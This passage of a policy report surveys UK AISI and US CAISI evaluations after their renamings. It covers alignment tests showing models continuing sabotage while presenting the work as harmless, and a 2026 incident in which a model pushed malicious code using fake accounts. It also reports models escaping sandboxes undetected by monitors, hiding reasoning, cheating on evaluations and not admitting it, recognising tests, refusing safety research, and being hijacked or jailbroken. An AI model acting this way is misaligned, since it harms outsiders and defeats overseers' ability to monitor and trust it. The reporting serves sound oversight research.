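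In December 2025 AISI described how it works with government and outside experts to prevent people from creating and spreading AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. In a joint exercise in July 2025, several countries' institutes tested AI agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity threats. The renaming affected the institute's work on crime more than any other area, because it created a team dedicated to crime.

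### Persuasion and other effects on people

The institute has studied social effects more broadly than its new mandate, with its focus on attackers, suggested.

The institute's largest published result since its renaming is a set of experiments on political persuasion, which appeared in *Science* in December 2025. Researchers measured how much conversations with chatbots changed people's views on political issues. Extra training for persuasiveness made models up to 51% more persuasive but also systematically less accurate. A campaign that trained a chatbot only to win people over could therefore spread falsehoods without intending to.

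About two months earlier the institute had reported on a large study of how people use AI to look for political information, an ordinary use that involves no attacker. In December 2025 it found that nearly 10% of people in Britain used systems such as chatbots for emotional purposes every week. Later it found that sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear, depends on how users phrase their messages. In June 2026 it released a test of whether AI systems disclose what they are when asked, covering text and speech in five languages. It also ran a pilot study of workplace productivity with a new government unit.

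Birtwistle's worry about neglected social harms was therefore only partly borne out. It does apply to bias, and funding may also have moved away from social effects. In April 2025 the institute announced 20 grants for research on making society more resilient to AI, but it had opened the competition for them in October 2024, under its old name. Its blog lists no second round up to October 2026.

### Alignment and loss of control

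In 2025 the institute began to publish alignment tests, which were missing from its earlier reports. These tests measure whether a model acts as its developers and users intend, including whether it respects the limits they have set. They complement capability tests, because a model that can do harm may never try to.

In March 2025, soon after the renaming, the institute set out its approach to technical solutions for "misuse and loss of control". That spring it released RepliBench, a set of tasks that measure whether a model could copy itself and keep running without help. It also published research on AI control, the study of restrictions and monitors that would contain a model even if its alignment failed. In late 2025 its researchers compared ten methods of detecting sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test.

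In November 2025 AISI reported its first alignment tests of named models, including a version of Claude Opus 4.5 that Anthropic had not yet released. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account and describes testing whether a model working as a research assistant inside an AI company would sabotage AI safety research.

The researchers simulated a company with Petri, an open-source program that uses a second model to generate the tested model's surroundings. The second model, here Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the simulated user's messages and made up the output of every tool. To make the simulation more convincing, the researchers copied the tools and instructions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, and told the tested model that it was working inside Anthropic.

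They built each scenario from four choices:

- The goal of the research, such as making a model less inclined to preserve itself, or merely better at mathematics.
- The activity, such as writing training data or summarizing experiments.
- Whether the model under change was the tested model itself or another one.
- Whether the tested model worked alone or with a user.

In every scenario the model had chances to do the job badly on purpose. Another model then read the records and flagged possible sabotage. The researchers checked a sample of the flagged cases by hand, and every case they checked was a false alarm. They found no sabotage by Opus 4.5 or the three other models in the study (Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5).

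That result is worth little if the models knew they were in a test and behaved well for that reason. Souly and colleagues therefore counted how often a model raised the possibility without prompting:

| Model | Mentioned a possible test, without written reasoning | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (pre-release) | 12.7% | 17.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.5% | 36.3% |

The figures include passing and hypothetical mentions of a test, after which the model often carried on as if the situation were real. Including these mentions overstates how often the model believed it was being tested. The figures may also miss cases where the model suspected a test but didn't write that down. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but the researchers had no access to its reasoning, so its result can't fairly be compared with the Claude figures.

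The researchers then showed each model two records, one from the institute's real use of Claude Code and one from a simulation of the same sort of everyday task, and asked it directly which came from a test. The best model, Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. But the models identified the sabotage scenarios much more reliably, often because the stakes were so high. The team had made the surroundings realistic, but the tasks were still unusual. That problem may have no full solution, since the behavior that matters most would occur in situations that models seldom meet in normal use.

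Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 also frequently refused to help, particularly with research that would reduce models' autonomy. Outside the test, Sonnet 4.5 once declined to help format text for this study because the research involved deception. Open refusals like these would hold up safety research that relied on such a model, though they are not sabotage.

The April 2026 follow-up tested Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 before their release, as well as Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, in 297 scenarios. AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* again reports no spontaneous sabotage, and Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 almost never refused.

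The researchers also ran a harder test, in which they gave each model the record of a task where earlier work had already begun a sabotage attempt, and checked whether the model corrected the problem or carried on. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. In 65% of the cases where Mythos Preview continued, its reasoning referred to sabotage while its output presented the work as harmless. The figure was 5% to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. These situations are artificial, though a company that runs several models together could have one take over another's unfinished work.

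The full study, *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* by Kirk, Souly and colleagues, found that Opus 4.7 raised the possibility of a test notably often. Its clean record could therefore reflect either better training or a suspicion that it was being tested. When asked, all four models could reliably tell the scenarios from real use. In a separate experiment that month, an open-source agent inside one of the institute's sealed test environments worked out which organization was running it and inferred the identity of a human operator.

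The institute's strongest evidence of misalignment came by accident, from a hacking test in July 2026. It gave Claude Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag challenge with internet access, as was then its usual practice, and with the model's hacking safeguards switched off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) found that no real-world harm resulted.

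A faulty task cannot fully explain the agent's behaviour, because in some runs it did the same thing when it had the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended. The institute drew the wider lesson, quoted in Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*, that harm may come from capable agents that exceed their instructions during internal research, as well as from people who misuse public models.

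The institute paused its riskiest hacking tests. It tightened internet access, began monitoring runs in real time and reconsidered how it designs the tests. By 1 October it could resume most of the paused tests (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

Its researchers also re-created the episode in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar but less prominent problems. In separate simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out such unauthorized attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models.

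A model that suspects a test may behave better than it would in real use, as Opus 4.7 perhaps did, or it may mistake real people for part of the test and behave worse. The institute and Anthropic agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested. But XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagreed about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they recognized the test. Current methods cannot easily settle that dispute.

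### Monitoring

Developers who cannot guarantee how a model will behave need to notice when it misbehaves. A common method is to have a second model watch the first one's actions and read its written reasoning. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell from such evidence what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. Earlier, in May 2026, the institute published *Loss of Oversight*, in which Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on 25 interviews with experts to forecast that oversight could weaken.

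Measurements followed on 2 December 2026. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected. Several of their figures appear in 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report:

- **Unwritten reasoning.** GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing out any steps that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes.
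- **Control over written reasoning.** When researchers asked models to leave certain content out of their reasoning, recent models did so better than older ones. They still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words.
- **Detection of forbidden actions.** Researchers told models to leave a weakly protected simulated sandbox while a monitor checked only their actions. Of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out, 45% succeeded without an alarm, against less than 15% for earlier models.

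The last figure leaves out the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused, so undetected escapes made up roughly one in six of all its runs. The researchers had also turned off this pre-release version's safeguards. The newest model they tested scored 32%, so scores have not risen steadily. The monitor caught nearly all escapes that required the most complex actions. All three experiments measured what models do when instructed, so they don't show how often models would do it unasked.

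In one pre-deployment test, Mythos 5.2 also considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). A year earlier, the figure for Opus 4.5 was at most 17%. The tests differed, so this is not necessarily a sixfold increase, but the difference is large enough to take seriously.

Anthropic made a narrower measurement, finding that in 43% of its audit records for Mythos 5.2, signs inside the model linked awareness of a test to an actual choice, as cheema noted in a post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026). The post criticizes Anthropic for barely estimating how this awareness changes the model's behavior. The institute's alignment results have the same gap, because the institute can count how often a model suspects a test but still cannot say what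 the model would have done if it hadn't.

### Whether the security label protected this research

The institute also pays others to work on these problems. Its Alignment Project announced its first 60 research grants in February 2026, and new partners brought the total funding to £27 million. The project is much larger than the earlier program on society's resilience, which made 20 grants of up to £200,000 each.

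A defender of the new name could argue that it protected the institute's work on loss of control. That risk can sound speculative beside fraud or nerve agents, and a government eager to please Washington might have cut the work when it dropped the word "safety". Treating loss of control as a matter of national security put it alongside threats that no minister would dismiss. The argument became easier to make after July 2026, because a model had attacked outsiders during a routine security test.

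The renaming does not seem to have prompted AISI's research on loss of control. In August 2024, before the renaming, the institute was already planning research on safety cases that focused on loss of control and autonomy. Its first papers on control came out within two months of the renaming, too soon for the new name to have prompted them. The new name may have made the research easier to defend, but there is no sign that ministers had planned to end it.

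Since the renaming, the institute's mandate has narrowed more than its work. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on the weaknesses of AI governance, describes a shift from broad AI safety to "narrower national security concerns". The institute did drop bias, but it still studies persuasion, emotional use and political information, and its alignment research goes well beyond what most people would understand by national security.

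Limited access to models also narrows the institute's work, and this has little to do with its new name. The detailed sabotage studies deal almost entirely with Anthropic's models, and in the first study the institute could read the full reasoning of only Anthropic's models. In September 2026, Anthropic reportedly left the institute out of pre-release testing for the first time, with Mythos 5.1 (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). The institute did test a pre-release version of the next model, Mythos 5.2. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* points out that no rule requires anyone to tell Parliament or the public when a developer declines to give access.

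By the end of 2026, research on loss of control had a political sponsor in the prime minister, Andy Burnham. The institute wrote to him on 29 November, and his office published the letter as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports the institute's position that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems. On 30 November Burnham told a parliamentary committee that humans must always retain control over AI systems, a principle his office put in the headline of *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

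## What the US center has tested since its renaming

The US center has published most about Chinese developers' models, the newest subject in its mandate. By May 2026 it had also completed more than 40 evaluations under its agreements with American companies, but little of what it found is public. It has done some research on measurement, including a study of how AI agents cheat on tests. Its published assessments include no tests for loss of control, the area in which the UK institute's work grew most over the same period.

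### How far Chinese models trail

America's AI Action Plan, a Trump administration policy document, directed the center to evaluate frontier models from China and publish the results. The center began with DeepSeek, whose R1 model had set off a rapid rise in the use of Chinese AI. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with three from OpenAI (GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks. NIST reported in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* that the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark, with the widest gaps in software engineering and hacking.

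The center later assessed Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking in December 2025, DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in July 2026. That July it also examined Moonshot's Kimi K3 with the UK institute. It ran DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, both open models, on its own servers.

For the 2026 assessments the center wanted to express how far behind a model was overall. It borrowed Item Response Theory, a method for scoring exams, and treated models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The model's chance of solving the task is then:

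p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

A model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty matches its ability. The center estimated ability and difficulty from the results of 35 models, using a scale where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a given task. It could then look for an American model of similar ability and count the months since its release.

Using this method, CAISI (2026) scored DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 points and GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, at 1,260. That gap means GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds of solving a given task. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, released six months before it, and similar in hacking to Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it.

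The size of the gap depends heavily on the test, as these scores from the GLM-5.2 assessment show:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (building attacks on browser flaws) | Not available | 21.4% | 40.7% | 57.2% |
| CTF Archive (capture the flag) | 32% (estimated) | 39.3% | 70.5% | 65.6% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 43.8% | 41.7% | 78.0% | 80.1% |
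| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 73.6% | 75.3% | 81.0% | 89.6% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 90.4% | 91.4% | 95.5% | 92.9% |
| OTIS AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 97.1% | 98.6% | 100% | 99.5% |

The Chinese models nearly match the American ones on tests where every model scores above 90%, but fall far behind on hacking and on PortBench. Any estimate of the gap in months therefore depends on which tests it includes. The center's calculation for V4 Pro included an abstract reasoning benchmark, where it scored 46% against GPT-5.5's 79%. The center left that benchmark out of the calculation for GLM-5.2, so the change of tests may explain part of the gap's apparent narrowing from eight months to six.

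The choice of tests also explains why V4 Pro matched models only two months old in DeepSeek's own results. DeepSeek selected the benchmarks it reported. The center wrote that it had committed to its list of benchmarks in advance, and the list included two that were not public.

Outside measurements broadly support the center's findings. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. But it also found that the best open models from any country had trailed closed ones by an average of only four months since January 2026, half the lag the center reported for V4 Pro. The UK institute's hacking tests that summer also pointed to a gap of less than eight months.

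The news site The Decoder objected that the center's chart for V4 Pro showed a widening American lead, while an independent index showed a steady one. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* added that the center probably had a political agenda. The center's text puts the usual American lead at roughly eight months, which supports the claim of a widening lead less than the chart does.

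UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covered only hacking. The two governments published it four days before Moonshot's deadline for making the model available to download. Kimi K3 completed "The Last Ones", the UK institute's simulated company network, in one of ten attempts. On average it reached step 17 of 32, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. On ExploitBench it never ran code of its own choosing on the target, which the best models did in about half of the 41 tasks. GLM-5.2 scored 24% on that benchmark in this assessment and 21.4% in the one published a week earlier, so small differences between models deserve little weight.

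### Security and political slant

The center tests for security flaws such as agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email. In 2025 tests, agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents running on American frontier models. The hijacked DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details in a simulated environment. When testers used a common jailbreak, the same model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

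A year later, GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking much better, which showed that poor resistance was not a fixed property of Chinese models. For each of four malicious tasks, the center chose the strongest of 31 public hijacking attacks and planted it in emails, calendar events and documents. None of these attacks succeeded. When an automated system kept devising new attacks, GLM-5.2 also seemed to hold out longer than other open models, though not as long as the closed American models.

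GLM-5.2's refusals were less consistent. It refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even under the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it refused none of ten tasks that involved building working attacks but had no openly criminal purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models.

In these tests, the American models ran with the extra filters their developers place around them, while the Chinese models ran without any. This is a fair comparison of what users get, since someone who downloads a model has no such filter unless they add one, but a weaker comparison of the models themselves. The center also cautioned that anyone running an open model can strip out its refusals, so the tests measure only how easily people can misuse such a model through prompts alone.

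The center measures political slant by asking models politically sensitive questions and checking the answers against Chinese Communist Party talking points. In 2025 the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading party narratives as the American models. For Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI used more questions and compared its answers across languages. The model agreed with about 26% of the talking points in Chinese and 7% in English, and it was even less slanted in Spanish and Arabic. The three assessments from 2026 do not include this test.

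While British ministers had excluded bias from government testing, security framing in the US brought one kind of it in, as "malign foreign influence".

### Objections to the DeepSeek report

The sharpest criticism of the first assessment came from Hartford, who makes models that refuse few requests. His *The Demonization of DeepSeek* (2025) called the assessment a political attack on open research and pointed out that the center had found no backdoors or spyware. Hartford accused NIST of blurring the difference between using DeepSeek's app, which sends data to China, and running a downloaded model, which need not send data anywhere. He also complained of secret benchmarks, missing comparisons with other open models, and a test that looked for Chinese bias but not American bias.

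Some criticism of the center's tests is mistaken. NIST does not claim in its summary that the center found a backdoor. Hijacking can affect a model on a company's own computer, because the attack arrives in the email that the agent reads. One of the comparison models, gpt-oss, is open, although NIST's summary has no separate security figures for it. Private benchmarks are hard for outsiders to check, but they protect against models that were trained on the answers.

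Hartford was right about bias, since a list of Chinese talking points cannot be used to tell whether American models favor American talking points. He was also right that the presentation was political. Lutnick used the release to say that "American AI dominates" and to call reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted".

The center's findings have not always favored American companies. In 2025 it reported that GPT-5 mini cost 35% less than the best DeepSeek model for similar results, a comparison that Axios highlighted in *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). In 2026 it reported that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper than the most comparable American model, GPT-5.4 mini, on five of seven benchmarks. It also called GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open model at its release. The center would have had little reason to publish these last two findings if it only wanted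 to discourage the use of Chinese models.

### American models under voluntary agreements

The center announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, noted that the center had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* cited Lutnick's directives and the AI Action Plan as the reason but did not list the changed terms.

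The agreements cover testing before and after release, and joint research. Developers often give the center versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none, so that refusals don't hide what the models can do. Specialists from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments. Some of the evaluations the center had completed by then were of models that were still unreleased.

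Information about what the center examined in those evaluations comes mainly from the companies. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI wrote that its work with the US and British institutes covered hacking, chemistry and biology, and "other national security relevant domains". The work later extended to attacks on the company's AI agents, and OpenAI credited NIST with insights about two new vulnerabilities. Some of the center's work was thus ordinary product security, finding flaws that a company could fix.

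Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes a broader research program. The company said it would work with NIST on tests that probe "unexpected behaviors, misuse pathways, and failure modes", and on shared datasets and procedures. It would also use its own tools for detecting compromised models, which could help the center search for backdoors. Microsoft announced an agreement with the UK institute at the same time. Only the UK agreement includes research on how chatbots interact with people in sensitive situations, a difference that matches the two institutes' mandates. NIST also announced agreements with Google DeepMind and xAI but gave no details of what it would test at each company.

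Some results for American models became public because assessments of Chinese models used them for comparison. The GLM-5.2 assessment even includes scores on nine benchmarks for the unreleased Claude Mythos Preview, tested with Anthropic's outer layer of safeguards switched off. These scores show a good deal about hacking ability, but not how much an American model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon.

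In June 2026, news organizations reported that the center had been ordered to stop publishing its test results, and a new executive order gave other agencies a classified process for measuring AI models' hacking ability. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to the White House asking that the center keep publishing its research where possible. He argued partly that the center's assessments of Chinese models helped businesses avoid unsafe models.

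### Research on measurement

To begin its study of cheating by AI models, the center's staff built an AI tool to search the transcripts of past tests. Hamin and Edelman report the results in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, which defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the testers built it. Some models searched the internet for the answers to hacking challenges or looked up newer versions of the code they were supposed to fix. Others disabled the checks that would have caught their errors.

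Such cheating produced a successful result in at least 0.3% of runs on the Cybench hacking challenges and a similar share on a software benchmark. The figure was 4.8% on the center's version of CVE-Bench, which asks a model to exploit known security flaws. There the models crashed the target server by flooding it, and the scoring program counted this as a successful attack. Cheating on that scale probably doesn't explain GPT-5's 29-point lead over DeepSeek V3.1 on the same benchmark in the center's 2025 results. But the rates are minimums, and Hamin and Edelman expect the issue to grow as models get better at solving problems.

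The center deliberately left out what this behavior might reveal about the models. NIST's *Background* to the study explains that violating the evaluator's intent matters for a measurement's validity, whatever the model understood. It calls models' willingness to violate the spirit of instructions a "separate and important issue". The UK institute studied that issue. CyberScoop reported that every model the institute tested for cheating attempted it, and that the models did not reliably admit it when asked. They also often left it out of their written reasoning.

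The center has also turned to the security of AI agents. In early 2026 it asked the public for advice on the subject. *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* (Hayum, Egan and Withers, 2026) is a response from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group. CAISI's technical blog covers competitions in which people devise new attacks on AI models.

A separate NIST division launched a testing platform, AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), in July 2026. Developers can volunteer their models for tests on data that NIST keeps sealed off (NIST, 2026). The first tasks measure how well models interpret images in quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, although Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) described the program as focused on safety analysis. In August, NIST released a draft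 method for organizations that want to design their own tests, summarized in ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). Both projects continue NIST's traditional measurement work, and neither depends on national security for its purpose.

### Coverage compared with the 2024 joint tests

The table compares the areas covered by the two joint reports of 2024 with what is publicly known about the center's later tests. "Unknown" means the center may have tested the area without publishing anything about it.

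| Area | Joint tests, 2024 | Chinese models since June 2025 | American models since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Yes | Yes | Yes, some scores public |
| Biology | Yes | Safeguards only; ability unknown | Yes at OpenAI, results unknown |
| Chemistry | No | Unknown | Yes at OpenAI, results unknown |
| Software engineering | Yes | Yes | Yes, some scores public |
| AI development | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |
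| Resistance to jailbreaks | Claude only | Yes | Yes, some results public |
| Agent hijacking | No | Yes | Yes, some results public |
| Political slant | No | Yes, in 2025 | Only for comparison |
| Loss of control | One shutdown exercise | Unknown | Unknown |

The new tests mostly examine whether outsiders can take over a system and whether a foreign government has shaped it, which are security questions in the traditional sense. The areas closest to loss of control, which the 2024 tests only touched on, are now the hardest for people outside the center to see.

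### What counts as a demonstrable risk

Whether loss of control counts among the "demonstrable risks" in the center's mandate depends on what a tester has to demonstrate.

If the standard requires only a dangerous ability, hacking meets it most easily, because the test closely resembles the harm. A model that builds a working attack on a real browser flaw has produced something a criminal could use. Several parts of loss of control would also meet the standard, such as a model copying itself or evading monitors, both of which the UK institute has tested.

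A stricter reading would require evidence that the ability leads to harm in the real world. That evidence is hard to get in biology, because no responsible tester would let a model help someone make a pathogen to see whether it worked. Testers use substitutes instead. The center's biology test of GLM-5.2 measured whether the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct. The center's draft guidance of November 2026, on measuring how much a model adds to what people can do, may help close this gap. Until then, biosecurity counts because the Commerce Department named it, and a standard loose enough to include biology would also include much of loss of control.

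But loss of control is also difficult to test for, because testers need to know what a model would do unasked, and a model that suspects a test may not show them. If a model does behave badly in a staged scenario, critics can dismiss the behavior as a product of the staging. A real failure would be the most convincing demonstration, but in the worst case people could not correct it afterwards, so a center that waited for one would act too late.

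There are still good reasons for the restriction. A measurement agency depends on results that others can check, and requiring demonstration protects it from pressure to call a model dangerous on thin evidence. The restriction does the most damage if the center ignores early signs of a problem because they fall short of the full harm.

In its cheating study, the center showed from its own records that models sometimes get around a task's limits when that helps them finish it. This is weak evidence about loss of control, since crashing a practice server hurts nobody and the models did not resist correction. But the center already has a suitable method, because a tool that searches transcripts for cheating could also search them for unauthorized actions.

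The UK institute's incident of July 2026 is much stronger evidence. It involved both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, MLex reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026). The institute called this "a shift in the risk landscape". A government body recorded the behavior in the kind of test that the US center also runs, so it meets almost any definition of "demonstrable". The incident fell well short of the worst case, but the critics of the phrase were still partly right, because the proof came by accident and only after models had acted against outsiders.

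After that incident, the word "demonstrable" is a poor reason to leave out loss of control. A national security focus does not explain the omission well either, since Kyle included the same risk in a British mandate built around national security. The Commerce Department's choice of examples and the priority it gave to China explain the omission better. Apollo Research, which studies whether models can evade safety tests, had asked NIST to address the dangers of AI agents that companies use internally, especially to automate AI research. Microsoft's agreement to probe "unexpected behaviors" may lead to such work.

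## How the classified US review of hacking ability works

When the Commerce Department limited the US center to leading unclassified evaluations in June 2025, it left open who would lead the classified ones. President Trump settled this for hacking on 2 June 2026, when he signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can break into computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, makes the final decision, with advice from civilian officials. The roles had been the other way around in the 2024 joint test of o1, when NSA specialists advised civilian testers.

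### From Mythos to the order

The immediate cause was Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software faster than defenders could fix them, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026). Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave a preview to about 150 organizations and experts in cyber defense, hoping they would patch the flaws before attackers learned of them. The executive order later turned this private arrangement into a government procedure, in which selected defenders get a dangerous model before the public does.

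Around the end of April 2026, White House officials briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on their first plans. The options included a formal government review of new models, but some officials preferred giving the government first access without the power to block a release, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). The US center announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI the day after news of these plans broke. Later in May, officials were planning a key role for the NSA, which might test models in classified settings before release, Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) reported.

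Trump dropped the draft on 21 May, hours before he was due to sign it. It envisioned 90 days of early access. He told reporters he disliked "certain aspects of it" and did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Twelve days later he signed a version that cut the period to 30 days. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser who had reportedly led the opposition to the draft, called the cut "a game changer" because companies could now comply without delaying their releases. He defended the 30-day figure by its effect on release dates, not by how long a thorough hacking test takes.

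The US administration wanted as few obstacles to AI as possible, but it changed course because a model had become very good at hacking. The US center's new name and mandate had little to do with any of this. The security framing did more to shape the response. Officials treated the problem as one for cyber defense and intelligence, so they built the review around the NSA and made its central test secret.

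### Who builds the test and who applies it

The review is based on Section 3 of the order. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, calls this section the most consequential part for AI developers. Trump gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to carry out the section.

The Treasury, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) and the Department of Homeland Security lead the work. The Department of War acts through the NSA's director, and Homeland Security acts through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The three departments must create a classified benchmark for AI models' hacking ability, keep it up to date, and determine the threshold at which a model should count as a "covered frontier model". The order contains no score, list of tasks or other definition of the term.

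The order's next sentence assigns "such a determination" to the NSA's director, which could mean either choosing the threshold or deciding that a particular model has reached it. Defense One (2026) took it to mean the second, while a later critique from the Federation of American Scientists took it to mean both. Either way, the director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other defense officials, but does not need their agreement.

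| Body | Building the benchmark and the access framework | Making the determination |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | Joint lead, on behalf of the Department of War | Its director decides |
| CISA | Joint lead, on behalf of Homeland Security | Its director advises |
| Treasury | Joint lead | No stated role |
| Commerce Department | Advises through the director of NIST | No stated role |
| US center | No mention | No mention |

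Commerce therefore has a say in how the test works but no guaranteed say in which models pass the threshold. The US center can take part only indirectly. NIST's director may draw on its staff, and the lead departments may coordinate with "other agencies, as appropriate". The order does not mention that the government already had a civilian body for testing models.

Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, objected that a company can decline to join the program but cannot refuse the label, because the NSA decides "through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest". The order's text supports him, since officials share assessments with developers only "as appropriate" and the order gives nobody a legal right to enforce it. But the NSA cannot run a benchmark on an unreleased model without access to it, so a developer that stays out can in practice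 delay the label until its model is on the market, when the agency can test it like any other user.

### What the 30 days cover

Developers take part through a voluntary framework, which the same officials had to design. A company can first ask the government whether a model still under development counts as covered. If it does, the company can give the government access to it for up to 30 days. The order doesn't specify how much testing officials may do to decide whether a model is covered, although they can hardly tell whether it meets the threshold without running it.

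The 30 days are counted back from the date the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", not from its public release. A covered model would thus go first to the government, then to these partners and finally to the public. The order sets no length for the partner stage, so the government might receive a model much more than 30 days before the public does. The government might also have the model for less than 30 days before the partners do, since 30 days is the maximum.

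The order does not define a trusted partner. The developer and the government choose the partners together, to promote "secure innovation" and protect critical infrastructure. Another section, which gives some idea of who might benefit, instructs CISA to help federal agencies, state and local authorities, and operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The "covered" label therefore marks a model as both dangerous in the wrong hands and useful to defenders.

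Section 3 ends with a provision that it must not be read as authorizing a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing AI models. The NSA's director can label a model but cannot use the label to stop its release. This limit applies only to Section 3, and another part of the order preserves agencies' existing legal powers. The Commerce Department used one of those powers the same month to impose export controls on two Anthropic models.

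*Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service explainer, suggests that early access could reveal vulnerabilities and routes to abuse sooner. It also lists three reasons the review could miss something: major developers might decline to take part, officials might define covered models too narrowly, or the time might be too short. The last concern is reasonable, since Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the UK institute's token limit, and a test with a higher limit would take longer. The explainer adds that the review would itself create a risk by gathering sensitive details about models in federal systems that attackers would want to reach.

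### A trial run with GPT-5.6

The government applied a rough version of this procedure before the framework existed. In June 2026 the administration pushed OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, starting with customers the government had approved. OpenAI complied but said this was not its preferred way to release models. It described the delay as a short-term step while it helped the administration develop the order's framework and a repeatable process for later releases, according to teiss' *OpenAI defers public rollout of GPT-5.6*. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, did not object to extensive safety testing but wrote that he did not like "the idea of the government picking the customers".

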